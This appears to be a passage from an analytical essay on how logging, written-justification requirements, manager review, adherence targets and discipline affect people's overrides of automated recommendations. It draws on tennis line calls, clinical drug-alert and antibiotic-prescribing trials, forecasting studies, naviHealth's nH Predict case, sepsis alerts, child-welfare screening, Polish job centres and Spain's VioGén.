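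Here the machine's result can overturn the person's call, and the umpires make their calls without seeing that result. The comparison is still useful because it separates keeping a record from acting on it. At the tournaments without challenges, Hawk-Eye was already recording balls, and television replays could expose a bad call. The challenge system let players use the recording to get a call reversed within seconds, in front of a crowd.

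The umpires responded by calling close balls in more often. Among balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, the share they wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed in by less than 20 mm, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. The total error rate for balls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

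Almog and colleagues attribute the shift to what happens after a reversal. Correcting a wrong "in" call during a rally settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players can dispute that decision too. Umpires seem to have shifted away from the error that was more unpleasant to have exposed, much as the threshold formula predicts. During matches, they also became less likely to repeat a mistake after it was publicly reversed, especially if it was a wrong "out" call.

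There is weaker evidence that the umpires took more care. On shots other than serves, errors within 100 mm of the line fell by 2.3 points, a borderline result. On serves within 20 mm of the line, where umpires were least able to see the bounce clearly, errors rose by 7.3 points. Extra attention can't much improve a judgement at the limit of human eyesight, and a change in which call umpires favour when unsure can make it worse.

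Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, so something else might have changed at the same time. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments that appeared both with and without challenges, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. The pattern within matches makes coincidence less likely. They also cite two 2026 studies of baseball's new challenge system, which also found that umpires adjusted their close calls.

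### When an evaluator can see reliance on AI

The most relevant recent experiment found that people overrode more when their choices were visible. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort blurred images into 16 categories. Workers chose a category, then saw the recommendation of an AI system they knew was right 85% of the time. If the recommendation differed from their choice, they could switch to it or keep their own answer. A human resources specialist would score them afterwards, and better scores improved their chances of a second job at double the pay.

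All the workers knew that the specialist would see their accuracy, and some were told that she would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurately they were likely to perform the same AI-assisted task again, so workers should have gained nothing by looking independent. Even so, when the AI disagreed with them, workers switched 64% of the time if their reliance was private and 56% if it was visible. Their final accuracy was 79.1% when their reliance was private and 76.4% when it was visible.

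Workers whose reliance was visible overrode the AI more often, but the additional overrides were no better than random. These workers took about two seconds longer over their first answers, which were no more accurate. Almog also simulated workers in the private group rejecting a random 14% of the recommendations they had accepted. Their benefit from the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points that workers gained when their reliance was visible.

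Workers apparently feared that relying on the AI would make them look unsure of their judgement. When they could choose a strength for their public feedback to mention, 25.8% of those who expected the feedback to reveal their AI use picked confidence in their judgement, compared with 11.9% of the private group. The fear had some basis, because when Almog later paid returning workers to score one another, with a reward that depended only on accuracy, they took off slightly more for accepting the AI's advice three more times than for one wrong answer. Telling workers that the specialist already had a good opinion of the candidates did not help, and some said it gave them higher expectations to live up to.

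This result doesn't show that override records generally encourage overriding. The evaluator saw a count of how often the freelancers gave way to the machine, and they expected her to disapprove of giving way. A nurse has the opposite incentive if the manager sees a list of overrides and is known to trust the software. In both cases, people guess what the audience wants and move towards it. The freelancers also had only a 30-minute job at stake and their errors were harmless, so the size of the effect may be very different in a hospital.

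No published experiment seems to vary only whether an organisation logs overrides. Almog's comes closest, but it varied how much the evaluator could see, and the company had everyone's answers in either case. Wilkins came close to varying the record itself by telling half of 40 people playing a simulation game that nobody was collecting data. But the other half were told they would be interviewed about their decisions, which is a much stronger form of accountability than a log. The groups differed in their scores and in how many resources they shared with an automated partner, but Wilkins did not measure overrides.

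## Having to write down a reason

Requiring a doctor to type a reason before she can override an alert changes three things at once. She has to make the effort of typing, she may think about the case again as she looks for a reason, and the reason stays on file, where a colleague, a manager or a lawyer may read it.

The effort of writing a reason is k in the threshold formula, and it raises the threshold whether or not the system is right. Second thoughts can raise or lower p, her estimate of how likely the system is to be wrong. Readers change B, which is how bad a wrong override would be for her. They may raise it by noticing a mistake that nobody would otherwise have seen, or lower it because she has explained herself.

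Most reason fields combine effort, thought and text, so it helps to begin with cases where people only had to make an effort and didn't have to explain anything. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied a Japanese hospital where physicians had to enter a password to get past certain alerts, in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. Entering a password takes a few seconds and leaves no explanation for someone to judge later.

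### Effort without a reason

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each table was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, so they knew which ones were wrong. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type the right one. Participants did not have to give reasons for their answers and would not be questioned about them.

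The researchers used the first three tables to test whether early impressions of the AI mattered, and found that they didn't. They measured performance on the other seven tables, where the AI's figure was wrong in four and right in three. People who had to type a replacement made fewer corrections. They accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones.

Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. Everyone judged the same seven tables, and the measure counts both kinds of error equally, so the needless corrections they avoided must have outnumbered the extra errors they missed. This difference disappeared in a statistical model that allowed for participants' age, sex, attitudes and time on the task. So a little extra work made people accept more wrong suggestions, but it didn't make their decisions worse overall.

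That balance would be worse in work where missing an error does more harm than making a needless correction. The AI was also wrong more often than right, which is unusual for a system an organisation has chosen to use. With a more accurate system, people would have had fewer errors to miss and more correct figures they could wrongly change, so the same shift in behaviour would have looked more favourable.

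Participants had to find the right figure as well as type it, and someone who couldn't find a better one might have concluded that the AI was right after all. This may have mattered for one table in which the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone without specialist knowledge. Only 21% of participants accepted the figure. The experiment rules out the effect of having a reader, but it can't fully separate the effect of the extra work from the effect of reconsidering the AI's answer.

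The effect was also small, and Beck and colleagues call it a "weak tendency". People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than the extra work did. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more of its errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

Beck and colleagues suggest that an employer who wants people to flag every error they suspect should have a separate group make the corrections. The people judging the AI would then have the same amount of work whichever answer they gave, which removes k from the threshold model.

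### When an override takes a phone call

A trial at hospitals in Philadelphia shows what can happen when k is very large. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists there usually phoned any clinician who ordered the two together, but some clinicians still prescribed them.

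*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a test of a stricter approach. Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners either to the usual practice or to software that blocked the second drug. Clinicians could get past the block only by phoning the pharmacy or by stating on the screen that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the on-screen option only seven times.

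The block worked as intended. After 57% of the alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, the same was true for 13.5% of the orders that would have triggered the block. The difference was largest in the first three months and then shrank, but it remained when the trial ended.

The block also kept necessary drugs from four of the 52 patients whose orders set it off. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. None of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals. The ethics board still stopped the trial early, though it had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the block to the control group.

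These were cases where someone should have overridden the software but did so late or not at all. But the trial is evidence about obstruction, and only weak evidence about records. Clinicians in both groups could end up speaking to a pharmacist, but those facing the block had to make the call themselves, and the order stayed on hold until they did. A hurried resident might well put off that call without thinking about who might read about it later.

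Strom and Schinnar don't claim that the block did more harm than good. Finding that out would also have required checking how many of the patients who received both drugs went on to bleed. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, includes another alert that may have done harm. Almost all the studies found that alerts improved prescribing, but in one, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. A researcher who looked only at whether doctors obeyed the alerts would have counted both the block and the surgical alert as successes.

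### Forecasters who had to justify a change

Requiring a reason might work better than blocking overrides, because the requirement is easier to meet for someone who has a good reason than for someone who doesn't. Business forecasting is a good place to test this. A company's software predicts next month's sales from past sales, and an employee can change the prediction. Her change may be justified if she knows that the company is about to run a promotion, but it will probably make the forecast worse if she has only seen a pattern in random ups and downs.

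Paul Goodwin, a management scientist, compared three ways of getting people to make better use of statistical forecasts in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000). The first made the statistical forecast the default, so that people had to ask explicitly to change it. The second required them to record a reason for any change. The third asked them how much to add to or subtract from the statistical forecast, instead of asking for a new forecast. Both the default and the required reason had this effect, and people's own forecasts became more accurate. Asking for the size of the adjustment was less successful.

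The result for the default suggests that a reason may not be essential. People who only had to request a change also improved, though they gave no explanation. Part of the effect of requiring a reason could therefore come from the extra step, or from making people notice that they are about to override something. Recording a reason adds some thought to that step, but participants in an experiment don't face a manager who might bring it up at their next appraisal.

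Average accuracy can improve even when people stop making some useful changes, if they also stop making many needless ones. In the earlier invented example, total errors fell even though missed overrides doubled.

Goodwin's abstract reports the improvement as a whole and doesn't count useful and needless changes separately, so some useful changes could have been lost. There is some reason to doubt that the loss was large, because the experiment concerned foreseeable special events, and someone who knows about one has a reason ready to write down. Giving a reason is harder for people whose knowledge is difficult to put into words. An experienced nurse may be right that a patient "looks wrong" long before she can say why, and a forecasting experiment about known events can't show how a reason field would affect her.

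Forecasters also make many small changes for little reason. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain. On average, staff had adjusted 75% of the statistical forecasts. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones had little effect and sometimes made the forecasts worse. A little paperwork would probably deter mostly small changes, because a forecaster who expects to correct a large error has more reason to complete it. In forecasting, the added effort may therefore discourage the overrides that help least.

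It is less clear whether thinking of a reason would have the same benefit. Fildes and Goodwin found that forecasters usually believed they had good grounds for their changes and were too confident in them. People can explain almost any movement in a sales graph. They might say that customers stocked up this year because they expected a price rise, and didn't last year because interest rates were high. More than a third of the upward adjustments outside the retail company went in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, and an optimistic forecaster can easily fill in a reason field.

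They nevertheless advise forecasters never to adjust without recording a reason. *Against your better judgment?* (2007), which draws on a survey of 149 forecasters, also recommends written justifications, and *Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter in the OTexts online textbook, says they guard against unnecessary changes. One argument for written justifications is that a company can later learn which reasons tended to be right, but this requires usable records. In the survey, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for every adjustment, but none of the four that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

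### A note in the patient's chart

The strongest evidence that a written reason can change professional decisions comes from a trial of antibiotic prescribing. Antibiotics don't help against colds, flu or most cases of acute bronchitis, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, is based on the idea that many of these doctors already know the guidelines. If so, teaching them again would achieve little, and social pressure might achieve more.

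Daniella Meeker and colleagues published the results in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2016. They randomly assigned 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, some or all of three measures. In one, clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for such an illness saw a prompt to type a justification, with a notice that the text would appear in the patient's record as an "antibiotic justification note". If they left the box empty, the record would read "no justification given". If they cancelled the antibiotic, no note would appear.

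The other measures were an on-screen list of alternative treatments and a monthly email comparing each clinician with the colleagues who had the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing. All clinicians, including those in the control group, received some education about the guidelines.

Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing in practices with the justification prompt fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%. In the control practices it fell from 24.1% to 13.1%, perhaps because of the education, a longer-term decline or the knowledge that researchers were watching. After subtracting the control group's improvement, the prompt's effect was about 7 percentage points. The email comparison had an effect of about 5 points. The list of alternatives had a similar estimated effect, but it was not statistically significant.

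The justification prompt required effort, gave doctors a moment to reconsider and left a note that others could read. The trial can't separate the effects of these features. The list of alternatives allows a partial comparison, since it also interrupted doctors but offered them other options and left no embarrassing note. Its estimated effect was 5 points, against 7 for the prompt, and both estimates are very uncertain. The interruption itself, rather than the note, could therefore account for a good part of the prompt's effect.

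The results after the trial fit best with an effect that lasts only while the prompt is in place. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a report from an infectious disease research centre, describes the 12 months after the researchers switched off all the interventions. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and continued to fall in the control group, from 14.2% to 11.8%. By then the two groups no longer differed significantly. Among clinicians who had received the comparison emails, the rate rose from 4.8% to 6.3% but was still lower than in the control group.

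If writing justifications had changed how doctors thought about coughs and colds, more of the improvement should have lasted. The researchers suggest that doctors quickly noticed when the on-screen prompts stopped, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves. An employer who requires a reason in order to change behaviour may have to keep requiring it.

The trial's most important feature for judging deterrence is that the prompt was usually right. It applied to illnesses for which guidelines advise against antibiotics, so most of the overrides it prevented were mistakes. A doctor who could write only "patient asked for it" had good reason to cancel the order. We can't infer from this result what would happen if the system were wrong in a third of cases, for example, and doctors had to defend their disagreement each time.

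The safety data offer a limited check on missed overrides. Meeker and colleagues counted how many patients who had not received antibiotics returned within 30 days with a possible bacterial infection. About 0.4% did in the control practices. The rate was significantly higher only in practices with both the justification prompt and the comparison emails, at about 1.4%. Some doctors in those practices may have withheld antibiotics from patients who needed them. The difference may also be due to chance, since the researchers compared several groups and practices with the prompt alone showed no clear increase.

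The prompt depended on the diagnosis, so a doctor determined to prescribe could also have avoided it by entering a diagnosis that justified an antibiotic. The main result would not reveal this, because the visit would have dropped out of the count of inappropriate prescriptions.

Trials in children's medicine suggest something similar. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review, found that measures involving accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than measures such as stand-alone digital tools. But the review groups accountability with feedback on performance, so it provides even less evidence about the effect of a written reason alone.

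### Reasons that explain nothing

Doctors see reason fields most often in drug alerts, where the fields have not made overriding rare. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. Across the 23 studies in the review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%.

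Reviewers in those studies judged anywhere from 29% to 100% of these overrides appropriate. The range is wide partly because the alerts differed. An alert about an allergy the patient doesn't have is easy to override correctly, but one about a drug dose for a patient with failing kidneys may deserve more attention. When most alerts are unhelpful, a high override rate may be desirable, and requiring a reason could do harm if it halved that rate.

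The reason field can deter someone only if filling it in takes effort, and doctors have found ways to do it with very little. At the two Saudi hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the most common choice from the menu was "physician approved override", which records only that a physician overrode the alert. It accounted for 43.3% of overridden alerts, and nobody chose a reason for another 37.7%, so about four in five overrides had no explanation. Some typed entries were gibberish, and even those in real words could be as uninformative as "allowed by doctor". Kentucky's bail judges could meet their own reason requirement just as easily, with "flight risk".

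Other reasons are more informative but may be untrue. In Alanazi and colleagues' hospital, the most common reason was "Will monitor as recommended", at 33%. In the Harvard practices, doctors promised to monitor in 43.9% of the overrides that Slight and colleagues examined, but they kept only about a third of the promises that the researchers checked. Some doctors may have meant to monitor but forgotten, or left the job to someone else. Others may have learned which option closes the window. A reason in the doctor's own words might have shown the difference, but only 3.6% of the overrides came with one.

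Some of the recorded overrides are hardly disagreements. In Alanazi and colleagues' data, 27% of overrides had the reason "will adjust the dose as recommended". A doctor who gives this reason keeps the drug but accepts part of the warning. A manager who treats the override rate as a measure of defiance would count that doctor the same as one who ignored the alert completely.

Choosing the top option on a menu like this takes a second and no thought, so the menu neither discourages careless overrides nor improves careful ones. It also leaves a statement under the doctor's name that may be false and could become evidence in court if the patient is later harmed. A doctor who thought about this would want to write something accurate or override less, but most people dismiss the window so quickly that few of them seem to consider it.

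In one randomised trial, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) directly tested requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding a drug alert. The trial included 1,963 clinicians in the same hospital system as the blocking trial and began in the same month. The alert concerned prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, another combination that can cause bleeding. The control group saw an ordinary warning. The other group had to pause and enter a specific "reason for override", according to the registry entry, University of Pennsylvania's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*.

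Requiring a reason made no detectable difference. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 25% of the alerts that required a reason and 28% of the ordinary ones. After statistical adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 22% higher with the required reason, but the uncertainty range ran from 31% lower to more than twice as high. A modest deterrent effect is therefore still possible, but not one as large as the block's, although the two trials compared their alerts with different kinds of usual practice.

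Doctors in both the painkiller trial and the antibiotic trial had to give a reason for going against a warning, so the difference in results needs explaining. One difference between the trials is who doctors were told would see the reason. Meeker and colleagues told doctors that their words, or the phrase "no justification given", would appear in the patient's chart. The registry entry for the painkiller trial mentions a reason but doesn't mention anyone reading it. If a reason field works because doctors expect someone to read it, then a field that nobody expects to see again should have very little effect, as happened in Philadelphia.

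But the trials differed in other ways. Doctors in the antibiotic trial had volunteered and just been taught the guidelines, so many probably agreed with the prompt before it appeared. A hospital resident who sees interaction warnings all day may have stopped taking them seriously, and may also have a patient in pain for whom the alternatives are worse. Being asked for a reason is awkward for a doctor who has none, but it hardly makes a doctor hesitate who believes, rightly or wrongly, that the alert is a nuisance. To find out how much the audience matters, researchers would have to give doctors the same alert and reason field, and vary only whether the doctors expected anyone to read their reasons.

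## Review by managers, adherence targets and discipline

The doctors in the painkiller trial may not have expected anyone to read their reasons. In many workplaces, a manager reads the record and can use it to question a decision, compare staff or dismiss someone. Some employers also require staff to get permission before they override. Each arrangement affects people's willingness to override in a different way.

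### Permission, review and targets

In an example with invented numbers, a wrong acceptance (A) and a wrong override (B) are equally bad for a nurse, at 10 points each. If her overrides aren't recorded, she overrides when she is more than 50% sure that the system is wrong.

| Arrangement | What it costs her | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No record | Either mistake costs 10 | 0.50 |
| She needs a doctor's permission | Asking costs 3 | 0.65 |
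| She needs permission, and the doctor takes half the blame | Asking costs 3, and a wrong override costs 5 | 0.53 |
| A manager reviews overrides and punishes wrong ones | A wrong override costs 20 | 0.67 |
| A target counts every override against her | Each override costs 5, right or wrong | 0.75 |
| She has used up her allowance under the target | Each override costs 12, right or wrong | Above 1 |

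Asking permission is a nuisance, but it can protect her, because a doctor who agrees to the override shares responsibility for it. But it also requires two people to recognise the system's error, and the doctor may know less about the patient than she does.

A manager who reviews overrides afterwards, and can tell good ones from bad, deters only people who doubt their own judgement. An adherence target also deters people who are certain they are right, because it counts correct and mistaken overrides alike. Its penalty therefore works like the effort of filling in a form (k in the formula), and can push the threshold above 1. Targets also tend to allow some overrides, so the penalty for one more may be small early in the month and large at the end, whatever the patient needs.

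### naviHealth's length-of-stay target

The company naviHealth, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, set a target of this kind. It manages rehabilitation for people in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to America's public health insurance for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth renamed the company Home & Community Care in 2024, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's Payer Issues.

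Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million earlier patients and projects how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, follows the patient's progress. To override the projection, the case manager has to get the patient a longer stay.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the company in 2023 for STAT, a health news site, in articles reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. According to internal documents they obtained, case managers had a target of keeping stays within 3% of the projected days in 2022 and less than 1% in 2023. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients combined, so if the software projected 100 days for ten patients, they could stay for no more than 101 days in total. If one of them needed seven extra days of intravenous antibiotics, the other nine would have to stay a combined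 six days less than projected.

The 2023 total included "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. If these stays were counted at their actual length, a patient who relapsed three days into a projected 15-day stay would have left the case manager 12 days to spare, making it easier to keep another patient longer.

Case managers could also miss a target this tight by chance. Suppose the projections are right on average and every patient leaves exactly when ready. A case manager handles 600 patients a year, each with a projected stay of ten days, and actual stays vary with a standard deviation of five days. She would miss a 3% target in about 7 years out of 100, and a 1% target in about 31. In those years she would appear to have overridden too much, even though she had made no mistakes.

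Case managers had to log every conversation with patients and nursing homes, according to a training document, and managers audited the logs. A presentation to staff compared their monthly results with the 1% target. The case managers it covered met the target early in 2023 but went over it in the summer, so the target did not prevent every long stay.

Former employees told STAT that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said the company put her on a performance plan and then fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. Because late paperwork was also a reason, it is impossible to tell whether she would have been fired for missing the target alone.

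The pressure seems to have begun before the 3% target. Former employees said that after UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020, managers asked whether people who repeatedly tried to extend stays needed retraining. In internal messages from 2021, staff complained that the company's physicians had cut off payment for patients who still needed intravenous drugs. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

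So some case managers spoke up and failed. Lynch and the other case managers whom STAT interviewed said physicians refused most of their requests. Being refused can discourage the next attempt even without a threat of discipline. If asking for an extension puts a burden of 3 on a case manager and only one request in four succeeds, her burden averages 12 per successful override, which is enough to raise the threshold in the table to more than 1.

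### UnitedHealth's reply and the Lokken lawsuit

UnitedHealth told STAT that naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave employees incentives to do so. A spokesperson said that the 1% target drew on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson added that if a case manager missed the target, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons, and that they would not apply the target to an individual patient's care.

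UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), citing statements from the company's own staff, says that case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, can approve further days but cannot deny them. It says that only physicians can deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The company accepts that care coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to stay, but says they set the schedule themselves.

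Even if all of that is true, the target could affect who loses coverage. A care coordinator who approves ten more days adds them to her own total. If she instead refers the patient to a physician who ends the coverage, her total stays low. The physician may decide purely on medical grounds, but the target gives her a reason to send him the case.

The documents are good evidence for the targets and the monitoring, but the evidence for discipline comes from former employees, most of them anonymous. *Class Action Complaint* (2023), which opened the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, also alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from the projections. It cites STAT's reporting or "information and belief" for this, so it is not a second source.

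The suit is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home after 19 days, and his family paid for almost a year until he died. The plaintiffs claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, which Potter explains is the share of challenged denials that they say were reversed. People probably challenge the denials that look most clearly wrong, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. A reversal also doesn't show that a case manager had suspected the error and kept quiet.

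A rise in denials also fits the plaintiffs' account, but its timing makes it weak evidence about the targets. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to Healthcare Dive. The 3% target applied only in the last year of that rise, and the 1% target came later. During the rise, UnitedHealth also began using naviHealth and then bought it.

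In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrode them. He let the plaintiffs continue with their claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Those claims now depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make its coverage decisions.

A March 2026 ruling on which documents UnitedHealth must give the plaintiffs could produce better evidence about discipline. UnitedHealth argued that care coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators don't deny care. A magistrate judge disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) and ordered the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and physicians who make recommendations about this care. She refused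 to make it hand over the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees.

The documents have to go back to November 2017, so they might show whether discipline changed after the software arrived. But they may be incomplete. UnitedHealth Group says it keeps personnel records in at least three databases, and that these may not include informal reprimands or the reasons for a dismissal. The company may therefore have no reliable record of how it disciplined employees who extended patients' stays, even though it could measure those stays against the projection to within a day.

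No court has ruled on whether the software denied anyone care, and the case is not yet officially a class action. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for that status and set December 2027 as the trial-ready date. Those dates may change, because at a hearing on 1 September she extended one deadline by a month and asked both sides to propose new dates for others (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

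### Nurses who disagree with a sepsis alert

*Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises an account that Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, gave the Wall Street Journal. Software flagged one of her patients as having sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Beebe was sure that it had failed to allow for the patient's leukaemia, but she said that she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, and the test for sepsis was negative.

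The hospital described its rules differently. It said it recommends blood tests after such an alert but does not require them, and that nurses who disagree should use their judgement and contact the physician. It said a nurse who overrides an algorithm faces discipline only if the decision is "blatantly against standards of care". In both accounts the nurse is supposed to talk to a doctor, but they differ on what happens to a nurse who is wrong. A nurse who believes she could face discipline will be deterred even if the hospital would never impose it.

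Beebe also represents the California Nurses Association at UC Davis, as Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* notes, and has pressed the hospital over other monitoring technology. That gives her a reason to stress the conflict, but it probably also means she hears about more such cases than most nurses do.

It isn't clear that her override would have been a good one. A needless blood test carries a small risk of infection and some expense, while untreated sepsis can kill. If missing a case is 50 times as bad as a needless test, the test is worth doing whenever the chance of sepsis is above about 2%. The negative result does not show that she had good reason to be 98% sure the patient didn't have sepsis.

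Scientific American reports a more dangerous case of acceptance in a Nevada emergency department. Adam Hart was on duty when a sepsis alert flagged an elderly woman with low blood pressure. The charge nurse told him to give her intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter and warned that her kidneys could not cope with the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

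Hart defied a superior to her face, so the prospect of trouble evidently doesn't deter everyone. But he had physical evidence to point to, and the possible harm was severe. The doctor's approval also settled the matter. If no doctor had been within earshot, Hart would have had to keep refusing on his own authority.

Becker's Hospital Review reports that in a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% (about 43) said they could override the system, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor.

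The union campaigns on the use of AI in hospitals, and the published summary does not explain how the union chose which nurses to survey. Nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the 24% may be too high for nurses in general. The survey is better evidence that permission rules exist than of how common they are. It also did not measure how often nurses asked for permission, or how often they got it.

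### Child-abuse screening in Allegheny County

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, kept overriding an automated system even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Workers on the county's child-abuse hotline decide whether to send an investigator. Since 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from public records about the family. For the highest scores, the county made investigation the default, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close a case without investigating.

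*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a software fault miscalculated some of the information behind the scores, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. The researchers later worked out what the correct scores would have been. Workers had changed their decisions when the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required approval.

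This is unusually good evidence because it separates overrides of wrong scores from overrides of right ones in real cases. It shows that workers can still make useful overrides under an approval rule. But we can't tell whether the rule was harmless, because every worker faced it and there was no comparison group free to decide alone. Some workers may have suspected an error and decided it wasn't worth taking to a supervisor.

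Overriding was common there. Ho and Burke (2022) reported for the Associated Press, in *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, that workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, watched and interviewed staff at the agency to find out why. The workers knew things about a family that the software left out, such as what the caller had just told them. They also felt that the software was wrong to predict a family's long-term risk when they had to judge whether a child was safe now.

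The same study found that pressure from the organisation, among other things, influenced how much workers relied on the tool. Interviews can show that workers felt this pressure, but not how many overrides it prevented. Workers still disagreed with a third of the scores, so it can't have prevented most overrides.

### Polish job centres and Spanish police

Polish job-centre advisers could override the software that sorted unemployed people into groups, but they almost never did. An adviser interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the group the software assigned determined what help the person could get. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that advisers changed the group in 0.58% of cases.

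In 2019, as Poland prepared to abolish the system, the Berlin research group AlgorithmWatch gave three reasons for this: advisers had little time to look into the details, feared repercussions from their supervisors, and thought the software was objective. The fear had some basis, since some local managers did discourage or forbid changes. But nobody measured how much each reason contributed, and any of them alone could produce a very low rate.

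The official override rate may also understate how often advisers changed the result. An adviser who disagreed with it could enter an answer differently so that the software produced another group. That would not have counted as an override, so a supervisor checking the override count would have had nothing to question. Where overriding is risky, staff may act on some of their disagreement in ways the record doesn't cover.

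In Spain, police use software called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers questions about the case, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the police must provide. The 95% acceptance rate mentioned earlier comes from the Eticas Foundation's *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Officers could raise the level but not lower it.

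Because officers could only raise the software's risk rating, each missed override left a woman with less protection than she should have had. Whether an override rate of 5% is too low depends on how often the software underrates the danger. If it does so in 4% of cases, officers may be catching nearly all of the errors, but if it does so in 20%, they are missing at least three-quarters of them.

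An officer who raises the level also creates more work for the police, which could discourage overrides even if no superior reviewed them. The audit's figure doesn't distinguish this effect from fear of blame, and raising the level seems unlikely to get an officer into much trouble. He risks more by leaving the level alone if a woman is later killed, although he could then say that he had followed the software.

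### Other explanations for low override rates

People might accept a system's recommendations because they fear a superior, but they may also be short of time, trust the system, or have no information that the system lacks. These explanations fit some of the cases much better than others.

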